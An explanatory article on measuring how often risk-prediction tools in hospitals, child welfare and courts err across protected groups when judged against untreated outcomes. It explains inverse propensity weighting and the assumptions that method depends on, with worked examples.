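# Identifying Counterfactual Error Rates Across Protected Groups by Inverse Propensity Weighting

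## Counterfactual error rates and the outcomes nobody records

A counterfactual error rate measures how often a risk tool is wrong when judged against the outcome each person would have had without treatment. Hospitals, child welfare agencies, courts and schools use risk tools to identify people who are likely to come to harm, and then act to prevent it. A doctor moves the patient, a caseworker opens an investigation, or a school assigns a tutor. When the action works, the record shows a good outcome for someone the tool had rightly marked as at risk. Researchers comparing a tool's error rates across races, sexes or age groups need the outcome without treatment, which nobody recorded for the people who were treated. Inverse propensity weighting is a statistical method for filling this gap. It uses untreated people to represent everyone, giving some of them more weight.

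Risk tools are common. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (Neher and Wolfson, 2026) cites an estimate that 65% of US hospitals were using prediction models in 2023. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2020) reports that US child welfare agencies receive more than 4.1 million calls a year about abuse and neglect, and that jurisdictions in four states were at the time developing or introducing risk scores to help decide which calls to investigate.

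### A hospital score that guided transfers

During the COVID-19 pandemic, a large health system in the American Midwest used a model to score acute care patients on their risk of severe disease, defined as intensive care, mechanical ventilation or death. The scores informed decisions about whom to transfer to one of the system's COVID-19 hospitals. *An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness in risk prediction* (Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson, 2023) evaluated the model on 3,519 adults who had tested positive between October 2020 and the end of 2021. A cutoff of 0.15 put roughly a fifth of them in the high-risk class. The paper compared the classification's error rates across six groups, formed by age (up to 54, or 55 and over) and race (white, Black or African American, or other). It defined the bad outcome as death or readmission within 30 days, which differs slightly from the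 event the model was trained to predict.

Five letters describe this case and others like it. The last column of the table shows what each one stands for at the hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where Coston and colleagues studied more than 30,000 calls.

| Letter | Meaning | Hospital score | Child welfare hotline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Protected attribute: a characteristic across which one compares the tool's errors | Age group and race | Race |
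| X | Covariates: other recorded facts that help to explain who got treatment | Other illnesses, medications, earlier emergency visits, laboratory results, vital signs | Details of the call, county records on the people involved |
| S | Prediction: 1 for high risk, 0 otherwise | Score above 0.15 | Score above a chosen threshold |
| D | Treatment: 1 if given, 0 if not | Transfer to a COVID-19 hospital | Opening an investigation |
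| Y | Recorded outcome: 1 if bad, 0 if good | Death or readmission within 30 days | Another referral within six months |

"Treatment" thus has a wide sense. It covers any decision that the tool informs, medical or not.

Every patient also has two potential outcomes. Y^1 is what would happen to her after a transfer, and Y^0 is what would happen without one. A patient with Y^0 = 1 and Y^1 = 0 would die or come back without a transfer and do well with one, so a transfer would help her. For a patient with both values at 0, a transfer changes nothing. Hernán and Robins (2020), in the standard textbook *Causal Inference*, compare a potential outcome to a person's genetic make-up, because it can be thought of as a fixed trait that she has before anyone decides on her treatment.

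We observe only one of each patient's two potential outcomes. If the hospital transfers a patient, her recorded outcome Y is her Y^1, and her Y^0 stays unknown. In an example from Hernán and Robins, thirteen of twenty members of Zeus's family receive a heart transplant, so the column for the outcome without a transplant has seven entries and thirteen question marks. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. A larger study does not solve it, because each additional person also has one unknown outcome.

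### Error rates, recorded and counterfactual

A risk tool can raise a false alarm or it can miss a case. The false positive rate is the share of people flagged among those whose outcome was good, and the false negative rate is the share not flagged among those whose outcome was bad. For the group with attribute value a, and with the vertical bar read as "among people with", the two rates are:

FPR = P(S = 1 | Y = 0, A = a)

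FNR = P(S = 0 | Y = 1, A = a)

These are observational error rates, since they use the recorded outcome Y. Coston and colleagues put Y^0 in place of Y in several standard measures, among them the false positive rate, the true positive rate (one minus the false negative rate) and precision, the share of flagged people who have the bad outcome. Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2021), in *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments*, wrote the counterfactual rates out for each group:

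cFPR = P(S = 1 | Y^0 = 0, A = a)

cFNR = P(S = 0 | Y^0 = 1, A = a)

Suppose 200 patients in one group would have stayed well without a transfer, and the tool flagged 50 of them. The group's cFPR is then 0.25, regardless of which patients the hospital transferred or what happened to them afterwards.

A tool satisfies counterfactual equalized odds if, among people with the same Y^0, its prediction is unrelated to the protected attribute. When predictions and outcomes are yes-or-no, this means that all groups have the same cFPR and the same cFNR. Mishler and colleagues gave this definition for a single attribute with two values. Wastvedt and colleagues extended it to several attributes by letting A be a list, such as age group and race, so that each combination of values is a group with its own cFPR and cFNR.

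Equal error rates are one definition of a fair tool. Others require the tool to flag the same share of every group, or require a flag to mean the same risk in every group. No two of these three conditions can hold together outside unrealistic special cases, so an auditor has to choose. Mishler and colleagues argue for equalized odds based on the decisions that follow the score. If staff act on the flag and on other considerations that, among people with the same Y^0, are unrelated to the flag or the group, then a tool with equal counterfactual error rates leads to equal treatment rates for people in equal need. That condition is demanding, since a doctor sees much more than a score, but the disparity in treatment rates can still be small if the condition nearly holds.

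### Why the untreated outcome is the target

When a tool helps decide whom to treat, it is useful to know what will happen to each person without treatment. Coston and colleagues point out that developers who train and test a tool on recorded outcomes are instead measuring how people fared under an institution's past decisions. For example, a model may flag a patient who recovers only because the hospital then moves her. Her recorded outcome is good, so an observational error rate counts the flag as a false alarm. Without the move her outcome would have been bad (Y^0 = 1), so the counterfactual error rate counts the flag as correct. Neher and Wolfson describe the same effect for predicted probabilities. If a group regularly receives an effective treatment, its members do better than the model predicted, and a sound model appears to overestimate their risk.

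The two kinds of rate agree where treatment has no effect on anyone, because Y and Y^0 are then the same thing.

One can object that a decision maker needs to know more than Y^0, since some people at very high risk are beyond help and others at moderate risk would gain a great deal. Coston and colleagues accept this, and say that their measures fit settings where help should go to the people at greatest risk, while other measures suit settings where it should go to those who respond best. Child welfare is a clear case for Y^0, because screeners must open an investigation whenever a child is in apparent danger, however likely an intervention is to succeed. The hospital is a less clear case. If it has few beds to offer, it could reasonably give priority to the patients who would gain most from a transfer, and Y^0 alone would not identify them.

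### Two meanings of "counterfactual"

In the rates above, "counterfactual" means "had this person gone without treatment". Many papers on fairness use it to mean "had this person been of another race" or "of another sex". *How I Would have been Differently Treated* discusses a proposal by Kusner and colleagues, which counts a decision as fair to an individual if it would have been the same had she belonged to a different demographic group. Such measures treat the protected attribute itself as a cause, and they are a separate family from the rates above.

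The weighting method takes group membership as given and corrects, within each group, for the fact that somebody chose whom to treat. Groups arrive at a hospital with different health, histories and chances of treatment, and the method does not try to make them alike, as randomising race or sex would. If the cFNR is 0.4 in one group and 0.2 in another, the tool misses twice as large a share of the people who would do badly untreated in the first group as in the second. This does not show that race caused the misses, or that the gap would remain if both groups had the same illnesses.

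The two questions can call for opposite actions. Coston and colleagues imagine a girl who is likely to fail an exam because her parents or earlier teachers gave her less support than they would have given a boy. A school that asks what her risk would be had she been male all along may find it low and give her no tutor, whereas a school that asks what will happen to her without a tutor finds the risk high and gives her one. Wastvedt and colleagues add that the causal assumptions behind counterfactuals of race or gender are hard to establish, and they do not take that approach.

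Readers still confuse the two. *FairLogue* (Souligne and Subbian, 2026) presents a software toolkit that includes a Python translation of the framework for several attributes. It describes the error rates as showing what would happen "If all individuals were randomly assigned group membership", but the definitions it prints use Y^0 and involve no such assignment. The confusion probably comes from a later step. Wastvedt and colleagues randomly shuffle the group labels, but only to learn how large the gaps between groups would look if the labels had no relation to the errors. They compare the actual gaps, computed from the real labels, with this benchmark.

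### Identification and estimation

The definition of cFPR refers to a variable that is missing for every treated person, so it may not be possible to determine the rate from data. Hernán and Robins call a counterfactual quantity identified when it can be expressed as a function of the distribution of the observed data. They assume an infinite study population to set aside chance. If two possible worlds had different values of cFPR but produced the same records, no number of records would let an analyst tell which world she was in, and the rate would be unidentified. For cFPR and cFNR, three assumptions rule out such pairs of worlds. Consistency concerns how the recorded outcome relates to the potential outcomes, conditional ignorability concerns how people came to be treated, and positivity concerns whether everyone had some chance of going untreated.

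Estimation follows identification and deals with the fact that real samples are finite. *Introduction to computational causal inference using reproducible Stata, R, and Python code* (Smith, Mansournia and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the estimand, which is the unknown quantity of interest, from the estimator, which is the method, and the estimate, which is the resulting number. In the example of Zeus's family, seven of the thirteen transplant patients die, which gives an estimated risk of 0.54 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.27 to 0.81. More patients would narrow that interval but would not correct for a false identifying assumption. Hernán and Robins warn that the stated confidence becomes overconfidence as a study grows, because the interval leaves out errors that do not shrink with sample size.

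A randomised trial is the most reliable way to identify these error rates. If the hospital had transferred patients at random, those who stayed would have been a fair sample of all patients, and the tool's error rates among them would have matched the rates for everyone, apart from chance. Observational data come from ordinary practice, in which, as Mishler and colleagues put it, "doctors naturally treat the patients they think are at high risk". The patients who stay are therefore healthier than average, and an error rate calculated from them alone applies to a healthier population than the one the tool is used on.

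### Why counting some people more than once can work

Hernán and Robins illustrate the correction with an example of twenty people, twelve in critical condition and eight not. Nine of the critical patients and four of the others receive a heart transplant. Among the seven left untreated, two of the three critical patients die, as does one of the four others. The death rate among the untreated is therefore three in seven, or 43%. This underestimates the death rate had nobody received a transplant, because critical patients make up 60% of the whole group but only 43% of the untreated.

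Inverse propensity weighting corrects for this by counting each untreated person more than once, so that the untreated represent everyone in the same condition. Four untreated people represent the eight who were not critical, so each counts twice. Three represent the twelve who were critical, so each counts four times. The one death in the non-critical group then counts as two and the two deaths in the critical group count as eight, giving ten deaths among twenty people, or 50%. Pollsters do much the same when they reach too few young voters and give more weight to the ones they did reach.

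The propensity score, which is the probability that a person receives treatment given the recorded facts about her, turns this counting into a general rule. In the example it is 0.75 for critical patients and 0.5 for the rest, so their chances of going untreated are 0.25 and 0.5, and the inverses of those chances are the weights of four and two. *An introduction to inverse probability of treatment weighting in observational research* (2021) describes first working out each person's propensity and then taking its inverse as the weight, and calls the reweighted sample a pseudopopulation. For counterfactual error rates, the weight is the inverse of the chance of going *untreated*, because Y^0 is observed only for untreated people.

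In the hospital case, the propensity depends on the patient's group, her covariates and also the flag, because the score influenced transfers. Few flagged 60-year-olds with poor oxygen levels were not transferred, so each one who stayed counts several times, to represent similar patients whom the hospital moved. An unflagged patient with good readings was very unlikely to be moved, so she counts about once. The analyst then computes each group's error rates from these weighted patients.

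Heavy weights make the estimate sensitive to individual patients. If one of the two critical patients who died without a transplant had lived, the estimated death rate would have fallen from 50% to 30%. The method also relies on the records. If doctors moved some patients because they looked frail, and nobody wrote that down, the patients who stayed are less frail than their charts suggest, and the weighted rates will be wrong.

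## Why error rates computed from recorded outcomes mislead

Two simpler calculations, done without weighting, do not in general give the counterfactual error rates. One compares the tool's flags with the recorded outcomes of everyone in the file. The other makes the same comparison using only untreated people, for whom Y and Y^0 are the same. Coston and colleagues describe both as standard practice.

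An invented example shows how large the errors can be. A hospital uses a tool on 200 older and 200 younger patients. Without a transfer, 100 patients in each age group would do badly and 100 would do well. In each age group, the tool flags 80 of the patients who would do badly and 20 of those who would do well, so both counterfactual error rates are 20% in both groups. Doctors transfer half of the flagged older patients and a tenth of the other older patients. For younger patients, they ignore the flag and transfer a tenth of everyone. Every transferred patient does well.

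| Calculation | Age group | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual rates | Both | 20% | 20% |
| Everyone, recorded outcomes | Older | 31% | 42% |
| Everyone, recorded outcomes | Younger | 20% | 25% |
| Untreated patients only | Older | 31% | 12% |
| Untreated patients only | Younger | 20% | 20% |

The tool works equally well for both age groups, but an auditor who uses recorded outcomes, or looks only at untreated patients, finds a gap between them. Among the older patients who would do badly without a transfer, transfers rescue 40 of the 80 with a flag and 2 of the 20 without. That leaves 58 bad outcomes, of which the tool missed 18, or 31%. The 42 rescued patients are recorded as having good outcomes, and 40 of them were flagged, so an auditor who uses recorded outcomes counts 60 false alarms among 142 patients with good outcomes. If she looks only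 at untreated patients, she counts 10 false alarms among 82, because doctors transferred half of the patients who were flagged needlessly, which removed them from her sample.

### How rescued people become false alarms

When error rates are computed from recorded outcomes, a correct prediction counts as a false positive if the person flagged gets help and avoids the predicted outcome. A group that gets more help can therefore appear to have a higher false positive rate. Coston and colleagues illustrate this with a class in which every tutored student passes an exam, but only boys attend tutoring because it conflicts with the girls' sports practice. A tool that perfectly identifies the students who would fail without a tutor then has a higher observational false positive rate for boys, since some of the boys it flagged were tutored and passed. In a second class, tutoring takes place at lunch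 and teachers assign it regardless of gender, but it helps only boys, and the rate is again higher for them. A difference in how much the groups benefit from treatment is enough to distort the comparison, even when they have equal access to it.

Recorded outcomes can also make a dangerous prediction look accurate. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) discusses a model that predicted the risk of death among hospital patients with pneumonia. The plan was to treat low-risk patients at home. The model gave patients with asthma a low risk, which matched the record, but they had died less often because hospitals tended to give them intensive care. The prediction would pass a check against recorded outcomes, yet a doctor who acted on it would withhold the care that had kept these patients alive.

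QRISK3, a model that British doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe statins, has a similar weakness. Its developers ignored statins that people started taking during the follow-up period, so a person may appear to be at low risk because similar people began taking the drug later.

### How untreated people differ from the rest

Leaving out treated people removes the rescued patients but introduces a selection problem. Error rates computed from untreated people alone are correct if, among members of a group with the same Y^0, treatment is unrelated to the flag. This was true of the younger patients in the example but not of the older ones, whose doctors acted on the tool. The condition will usually fail where staff use the tool to decide whom to treat.

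The condition can fail even if staff never see the score, because the facts behind the score also influence their decisions. Coston and colleagues note that child welfare screeners are more likely to investigate a call if the alleged perpetrator has a history of abuse. These cases come with more information, so a model may separate high from low risk better among them than among uninvestigated calls. An auditor who looks only at the uninvestigated calls would miss this difference.

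The PREDICT model of cardiovascular risk, built on primary care data from more than 400,000 New Zealanders, shows how outcomes among untreated people can mislead. For a woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication, the model gives an 11% risk of cardiovascular disease within five years. For the same woman without medication it gives 8%, and van Geloven and colleagues point out that a model built only on unmedicated people would give about the same figure. The likely explanation is that doctors prescribed the medication to people with earlier episodes of high blood pressure, which the model did not include, so those who went without were healthier to begin with. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that she would be safer without medication.

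Some researchers make the same mistake in reverse and use only treated people. In a review of prognostic models for ECMO, a therapy that uses a heart-lung bypass machine, all 58 studies had used only patients who received it. The stated primary aim of 11 of these studies was to support the decision whether to start ECMO.

### Choosing between two models

Comparing the shortcuts with the true error rates requires data that contain Y^0 for everyone. Coston and colleagues simulated 100,000 such cases, split equally between two groups. The groups had the same distribution of untreated risk, and treatment cut every person's risk by 90%. In one group 71% of people received treatment, and in the other 40% did. The average rate of bad outcomes would have been 0.40 without treatment, but the recorded rate was 0.17.

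They then trained two models on the data. The observational model predicted the recorded outcome, and the counterfactual model predicted the outcome without treatment. The observational model appeared better when evaluated against recorded outcomes, but the counterfactual model was better when evaluated against the true Y^0. Evaluation on untreated cases gave inaccurate results because it left out how the models performed on the treated. The paper's own method, a doubly robust estimator that combines a model of treatment with a model of the outcome, came closest to the truth. The simulation favored this method because both of its component models had the correct form by design, which an analyst with real data cannot count on.

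Variations on the simulation gave similar results. When treatment only halved the risk, the two models differed less, but both shortcuts still gave wrong estimates of calibration, which is the match between predicted risks and actual frequencies. With treatment added as an input, the observational model still severely underestimated the risk of treated cases.

The same paper tested the two kinds of model on calls to the Allegheny County hotline, with over 1,000 features recorded for each call. Earlier work on the hotline had predicted the removal of a child from home rather than another referral. But removals are recorded only for families under investigation, so they cannot be used to estimate the risk without an investigation.

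The observational model seemed better than the counterfactual model when both were evaluated against recorded outcomes, and the counterfactual model seemed to overestimate risk. The two did equally well among calls that were not investigated. The counterfactual model did better in the doubly robust evaluation, which showed that the observational model underestimated risk. The counterfactual model also seemed poorly calibrated by race against recorded outcomes, because black families' cases were more likely to be investigated, and investigation reduces risk. It was well calibrated for both black and white cases by the doubly robust estimate.

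Nobody knows the true Y^0 of the families the county investigated, so Coston and colleagues looked for other checks. Social workers investigate some calls, offer services to some of those families, and place some children outside the home. If the workers judge risk competently, a good model's scores should rise with each step. The counterfactual model's scores did, but the observational model classified more cases as high-risk among the calls workers screened out than in any of the treated groups.

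The researchers also measured how well each model identified later placements, which neither had been trained to predict. They used the AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random case with the outcome above a random case without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The observational model scored 0.48 for placement and 0.40 for the offer of services, while the counterfactual model scored 0.62 and 0.63. With half of all calls screened in, as was then the practice, the observational model would have screened out nearly 50% of the cases that ended in placement, compared with 27% for the counterfactual model.

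These checks are indirect. The agency that keeps the records also decides on placement, so a model could do well by reproducing the agency's biases. Placement also reflects risk under investigation, which indicates risk without investigation only if the two have common causes. Even so, it is hard to defend a model that does worse than chance at identifying the families social workers later judged to be in most danger. The most likely cause of this poor performance is that successful interventions had lowered the recorded risk.

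### Equal recorded rates and unequal counterfactual rates

In the hospital example, the shortcuts showed a gap between groups that did not exist. They can also hide a real one, as Mishler and colleagues demonstrate with a simulated school district that assigns tutors to students at risk of failing. Three quantities describe the situation:

- The need rate is the share of a group who would fail without a tutor. It is 0.4 in the minority group, which makes up 30% of students, and 0.2 in the majority group.
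- The opportunity rate is the share of those in need who get a tutor. It is 0.6 in the minority group and 0.4 in the majority group.
- The intervention strength is the probability that a student who would fail without a tutor would pass with one. It is the same for both groups, and the simulation varies it from 0 to 1.

Some students also get a tutor without needing one, and tutoring never causes anyone to fail. The district's tool has an observational false positive rate of 0.1 and a false negative rate of 0.2 in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds on recorded outcomes.

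The counterfactual true positive rate is the share flagged among students who would fail without a tutor. Such a student has a pass on record if she gets a tutor and the tutoring works, which happens with probability opportunity rate × intervention strength. Otherwise she has a fail. The tool flags 80% of students with a recorded fail and 10% of those with a recorded pass. If it flags rescued students at the same 10% as others who pass, then:

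cTPR = 0.8 × (1 − opportunity × strength) + 0.1 × opportunity × strength

cTPR = 0.8 − 0.7 × opportunity × strength

Suppose the strength is 0.5, so that tutoring enables half of the students who would otherwise fail to pass, and each group has 100 students who would fail without a tutor. In the minority group, 60 of them get a tutor and 30 pass as a result. The tool flags 56 of the 70 who fail and 3 of the 30 who pass, or 0.59 of the 100 students. In the majority group, 40 get a tutor and 20 pass as a result. The tool flags 64 of the 80 who fail and 2 of the 20 who pass, or 0.66 of the 100 students. The tool therefore misses more of the minority students who need help, but the observational rates do not show this difference. Looking only at untutored students would not reveal it either if the flag depends only on the recorded result, because the tool would then flag 80% of the untutored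 students who fail in each group.

By the formula, the gap is 0.14 times the intervention strength, so it is zero if tutoring has no effect and 0.14 if tutoring always works.

The gap matters once the school follows the tool. If the school gives tutors to exactly the students the tool flags, and the strength is 0.8, the share of minority students in need who get a tutor falls from 60% to 46%, while the majority share rises from 40% to 58%. Mishler and colleagues conclude that the tool harms the minority group at any strength above 0.5, though the formula gives a threshold of about 0.48.

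The derivation assumes, as the paper states, that among students of the same group with the same recorded outcome, the flag is unrelated to Y^0. The paper suggests that this would hold if, for example, the tool predicted the recorded outcome very well. In practice, a tool would probably flag rescued students more often than students who never needed help, since their earlier marks are likely to be worse. Suppose it flags 40% of rescued students in both groups, with the observational rates and the strength of 0.5 unchanged. The gap between the true positive rates then shrinks, to 0.68 versus 0.72, but a gap opens between the counterfactual false positive rates, which were both 0.1 and are now 0.04 and 0.085.

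### When recorded parity implies counterfactual parity

Coston and colleagues proved three theorems about when parity in recorded outcomes implies parity in untreated outcomes, one each for base rate parity, predictive parity and equalized odds. Base rate parity means that the bad outcome is equally common in every group. Predictive parity means that it is equally common across groups among people with the same flag. In each case, the implication holds if and only if a balance condition is met.

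The balance condition is simplest for base rates. A group's recorded rate of bad outcomes equals the rate it would have had without treatment, minus the net share of the group that treatment saved. If two groups have equal recorded rates, their rates without treatment are equal exactly when treatment saved the same net share of each. For predictive parity, this must be true among people with the same flag. Equalized odds is more complicated because each observational error rate mixes treated people, whose recorded outcome is Y^1, with untreated people, whose recorded outcome is Y^0. The condition then requires any difference between a group and the whole population in the treated part to exactly offset the difference in the untreated part.

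The paper also gives independence conditions that guarantee balance. They are stricter than balance but easier to interpret. For equalized odds, the bad outcome must be equally common in every group, both in the records and if no one were treated. People with the same flag and the same outcome without treatment (Y^0) must have the same chance of treatment whatever their group. Finally, the flag, the treatment and the outcome under treatment must have the same joint distribution in every group.

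These conditions are unlikely to all hold in practice. Coston and colleagues cite research suggesting that people of certain races are more likely to get an intervention in child welfare and criminal justice even at the same true risk. A treatment that works better for one group, like the lunchtime tutor, would also violate the conditions. When the conditions fail, balance could hold only by numerical coincidence. The theorems do not assume conditional ignorability, so they apply even where staff acted on facts missing from the data.

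The theorems cover only exact equality and do not establish how far apart the counterfactual rates are when the conditions nearly hold. In the tutoring example, a weak treatment or similar opportunity rates would make the gap negligible. An auditor who finds equal observational rates therefore needs to know how effective the treatment was and how evenly staff gave it out.

### A fairness correction that widened the gap

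Developers can adjust a model's scores to make its error rates equal across groups. Coston and colleagues applied an established method of this kind to the counterfactual model in their simulation, measuring errors against recorded outcomes. They computed the error rates by averaging the scores themselves, so a person with a bad outcome and a score of 0.7, for example, adds 0.3 to the false negatives.

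| Rate | Correction | Group with 71% treated | Group with 40% treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observational false negative rate | Before | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| | After | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Counterfactual false negative rate | Before | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| | After | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Observational false positive rate | Before | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| | After | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Counterfactual false positive rate | Before | 0.33 | 0.33 |
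| | After | 0.30 | 0.34 |

The original model was already fair by the counterfactual standard. The correction removed a two-point gap between the groups in the observational false negative rate but created a six-point gap in the counterfactual rate. This further disadvantaged the group that had received less treatment. Another common correction reweights the training data until the recorded bad outcome is equally common in both groups. It made the previously equal untreated base rates unequal.

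The damage depended on how much the treatment reduced risk. When the simulated treatment cut risk by 70% instead of 90%, the gap after correction was only about one point, although both groups' false negative rates still rose from about 0.50 to about 0.65. The researchers did not try the corrections on the Allegheny data, where base rates and error rates were already balanced by race, so the evidence that a correction can backfire in this way comes from simulated data.

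### Audits of tools in use

Recent evaluations of deployed tools still rely on these shortcuts. Pretrial risk scores are an example of untreated-only evaluation. The treatment is detention, and Y^0 is what a defendant would do if released. California law defines the target the same way. Sonoma County's *Sonoma SB 36 County PSA Validation* (2023) quotes the law as requiring a validation to measure the risk of a new offence "if the person is released before the adjudication" of the current one, along with any bias by gender, race or ethnicity.

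*Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) tested the Public Safety Assessment, a score that judges consult when deciding on release, on 10,872 felony cases in New Mexico. The study excluded defendants who stayed in custody until their cases closed. Including them would have been worse, since a person in jail has little opportunity to miss a court date or to reoffend outside. The report describes the remaining sample as "the population for whom pretrial risk assessment is most relevant", but judges also use the score on the defendants they go on to detain, who probably include many of the riskiest. The study compared the score's performance for men and women, but not by race, because race data were missing for 64.6% of the sample. If judges act on high scores more often for one sex, the comparison has the same flaw as the one between older and younger patients.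 A validation and bias study from Fulton County, Georgia, listed on the Advancing Pretrial website, also covered only people released before their cases ended.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a tool that 731 US hospitals were using to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The study covered 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems while the tool was sending alerts to staff. Patients counted as sepsis cases only if they showed signs of organ dysfunction and had received a body fluid culture and antibiotics. An alert that prompts a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics can therefore help get the patient counted as a sepsis case, which makes the tool look more accurate than it is.

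Wong and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They note that the rate of sepsis was no higher than before the tool was introduced, and that an earlier version had already been triggering alerts. This offers limited reassurance, because both periods had alerts. Their fairness audit by age, sex, race and ethnicity used the same outcomes. It found no notable differences in accuracy beyond those associated with each group's rate of sepsis, but it could not distinguish a tool that works equally well for every group from one whose alerts staff heed more for some groups than for others.

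Some evaluators have found partial remedies. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, checked a risk score against hospital records that the tool's developers did not have. In the control group, higher scores were associated with more harm to children, and this held across racial, gender and socioeconomic groups.

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the same sepsis tool in the Mass General Brigham hospitals, with its scores hidden from clinicians. The tool's AUROC was 0.89 under one common definition of sepsis. It fell to 0.75 when the study counted only predictions made before a doctor first ordered a lactate test, an early sign that someone suspects sepsis, although a measure based on precision improved. Much of the tool's apparent ability to tell patients apart thus came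 from predictions made after clinicians had begun to act. Hiding the scores kept the tool from influencing its own results, but the recorded outcomes still depended on whom doctors treated, because they went on treating patients as usual.

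## The three assumptions and what each rules out

Weighted untreated people can represent everyone only if consistency, conditional ignorability and positivity hold. An analyst can partly check positivity against her data, but for the other two she has to rely on what she knows about how staff made decisions and what they recorded.

Researchers often leave the assumptions unstated. *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data*, a review of 79 studies, found that 54 never mentioned positivity and only nine mentioned consistency. Seven mentioned or checked all three.

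### Consistency

Consistency means that a person's recorded outcome is the potential outcome under the treatment she actually received:

Y = D × Y^1 + (1 − D) × Y^0

For an untreated person, D is 0, so the formula reduces to Y = Y^0. Estimating counterfactual error rates requires only this case, because the weighting method never uses the outcomes of treated people.

The formula assumes that each person has a single outcome without treatment, whatever happens to other people, so it is not true by definition. In Mishler and colleagues' criminal justice example, whether a defendant reoffends must not depend on whether the courts detain or release anyone else. This is reasonable for most strangers but doubtful for two people who commit burglaries together.

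The assumption is plausible for child welfare calls. Coston and colleagues argue that investigating one family is unlikely to change what happens to another. Siblings are an exception, so the researchers gave all children in a family the same treatment value.

The assumption that one patient's transfer does not affect another's outcome is less plausible on a crowded hospital ward. When a hospital transfers ten patients, its nurses have more time for those who stay, and some of these may survive who would have died if nobody had left. If the tool flagged these patients, the weighted calculation counts correct flags as false alarms, because their recorded outcomes are good. A shortage of beds at the receiving hospital does not cause this problem by itself. The outcome of a patient who stays because someone else took the last bed still shows what happens without a transfer, as long as other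 patients' transfers do not change her care.

Consistency also becomes unclear when one label covers several things. *Target trial emulation shows that supported causal effects of religious attendance* notes that religious attendance includes different traditions, congregation sizes and styles of ritual, which makes an average effect hard to interpret even if the estimate is unbiased. For counterfactual error rates, only variety among the untreated matters, because the rates depend only on untreated outcomes. Patients who are not transferred might stay on a general ward or go to intensive care in the same hospital, so Y^0 refers to whatever mixture of care the hospital gave them.

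The line between treated and untreated can be unclear, as it is in the COMPAS data. COMPAS is a set of tools for assessing the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and the news organisation ProPublica collected scores and criminal records from Broward County, Florida, for 2013 to 2016. The treatment is detention before trial, but the data show only when a defendant entered and left jail, not whether she was released. Mishler and colleagues therefore counted defendants as untreated if they left within three days of arrest, a cutoff they call "somewhat arbitrary". Under this rule, someone who went home after an hour and someone who spent almost three days in a cell are both untreated, although the longer stay could make a person lose her job and affect what she does next.

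An analyst cannot determine from data whether consistency holds, because nobody can observe the same patient on both a crowded ward and an emptier one. One warning sign is that similar untreated patients did better in weeks with many transfers than in weeks with few. Other people's transfers may then have affected their outcomes, though the weeks could also have differed in other ways.

### Conditional ignorability

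Conditional ignorability means that, among people with the same attribute, covariates and prediction, treatment is unrelated to the untreated outcome. For a yes-or-no outcome this is:

P(Y^0 = 1 | D = 1, A, X, S) = P(Y^0 = 1 | D = 0, A, X, S)

Among flagged white patients over 55 with the same illnesses and oxygen readings, the hospital transferred some and kept others. Under ignorability, the two sets of patients would have done equally well without a transfer, apart from chance.

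Textbooks usually assume more than this. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) requires treatment to be unrelated to both potential outcomes, because it aims to estimate the effect of treatment. Error rates defined by Y^0 only require treatment to be unrelated to Y^0. This assumption can therefore hold when doctors keep some patients because a long ambulance ride would be dangerous for them, even if nobody records this, as long as those patients face the same risk as others when they stay.

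X must include every fact that influenced both the decision and the untreated outcome, but it can omit facts that influenced only one of them. For example, the number of free beds may affect whom doctors transfer without affecting how patients do if they stay. The covariates in X must also describe people as they were before the decision, since a reading taken after a transfer may reflect the transfer.

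Coston and colleagues call the assumption "untestable" but think it may be reasonable for the Allegheny County hotline, because the records capture most of what call workers use to decide. Each call has more than 1,000 features, including the types of allegation, the worker's own ratings of risk and danger, and the criminal justice, child welfare and behavioural health histories of the people involved. The ratings are especially useful because they capture some of the worker's judgement, but she may still react to something they don't convey, such as fear in a caller's voice. Having many features helps only to the extent that they cover what workers responded to.

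The COMPAS data are much more limited. Mishler and colleagues had 5,278 defendants and four covariates: sex, age in three bands, number of earlier crimes, and whether the charge was a felony or a misdemeanour. A judge may also know about a defendant's job, family and past behaviour on bail, and a defendant's money affects whether she can pay bail. Several of these factors plausibly affect reoffending too.

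The researchers estimated a cFPR of 0.43 (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.49) for African-American defendants and 0.24 (0.18 to 0.31) for white defendants. ProPublica's analysis of recorded outcomes found a disparity in the same direction. But the researchers "resist drawing strong substantive conclusions", because it is difficult to judge whether ignorability and positivity are plausible without consulting experts on the courts. The confidence intervals do not account for the possibility that judges acted on facts missing from the file.

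An invented example shows why records of this kind cannot test ignorability. A hospital has 100 flagged patients with identical charts. It transfers 50, who all do well, and 30 of the 50 who stay do badly. There are at least two ways this could have happened:

- Without any transfers, 60 of the 100 would have done badly. Doctors chose whom to transfer at random, so 30 of the 60 stayed.
- Without any transfers, 80 of the 100 would have done badly. Doctors could see who was in danger and transferred 50 of the 80. The other 30 stayed, along with the 20 who were never in danger.

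The records are the same whether doctors chose at random or could see who was in danger. Weighting counts each patient who stayed as two patients and gives 60 bad outcomes, which is correct in the first case and too low in the second. Analysts who doubt ignorability can calculate bounds on the error rates instead.

### Positivity

Positivity means that every kind of person, as defined by A, X and S, has some chance of going untreated:

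π(A, X, S) < 1

Coston and colleagues call this weak positivity. Mishler and colleagues make the slightly stronger assumption that the chance of going untreated never falls below some fixed number above zero. If that number is 0.01, no untreated person gets a weight above 100. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) explain in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* that weak positivity is enough to identify an average treatment effect, but that without a fixed minimum there is no general guarantee that estimates will improve at the usual rate as the sample grows.

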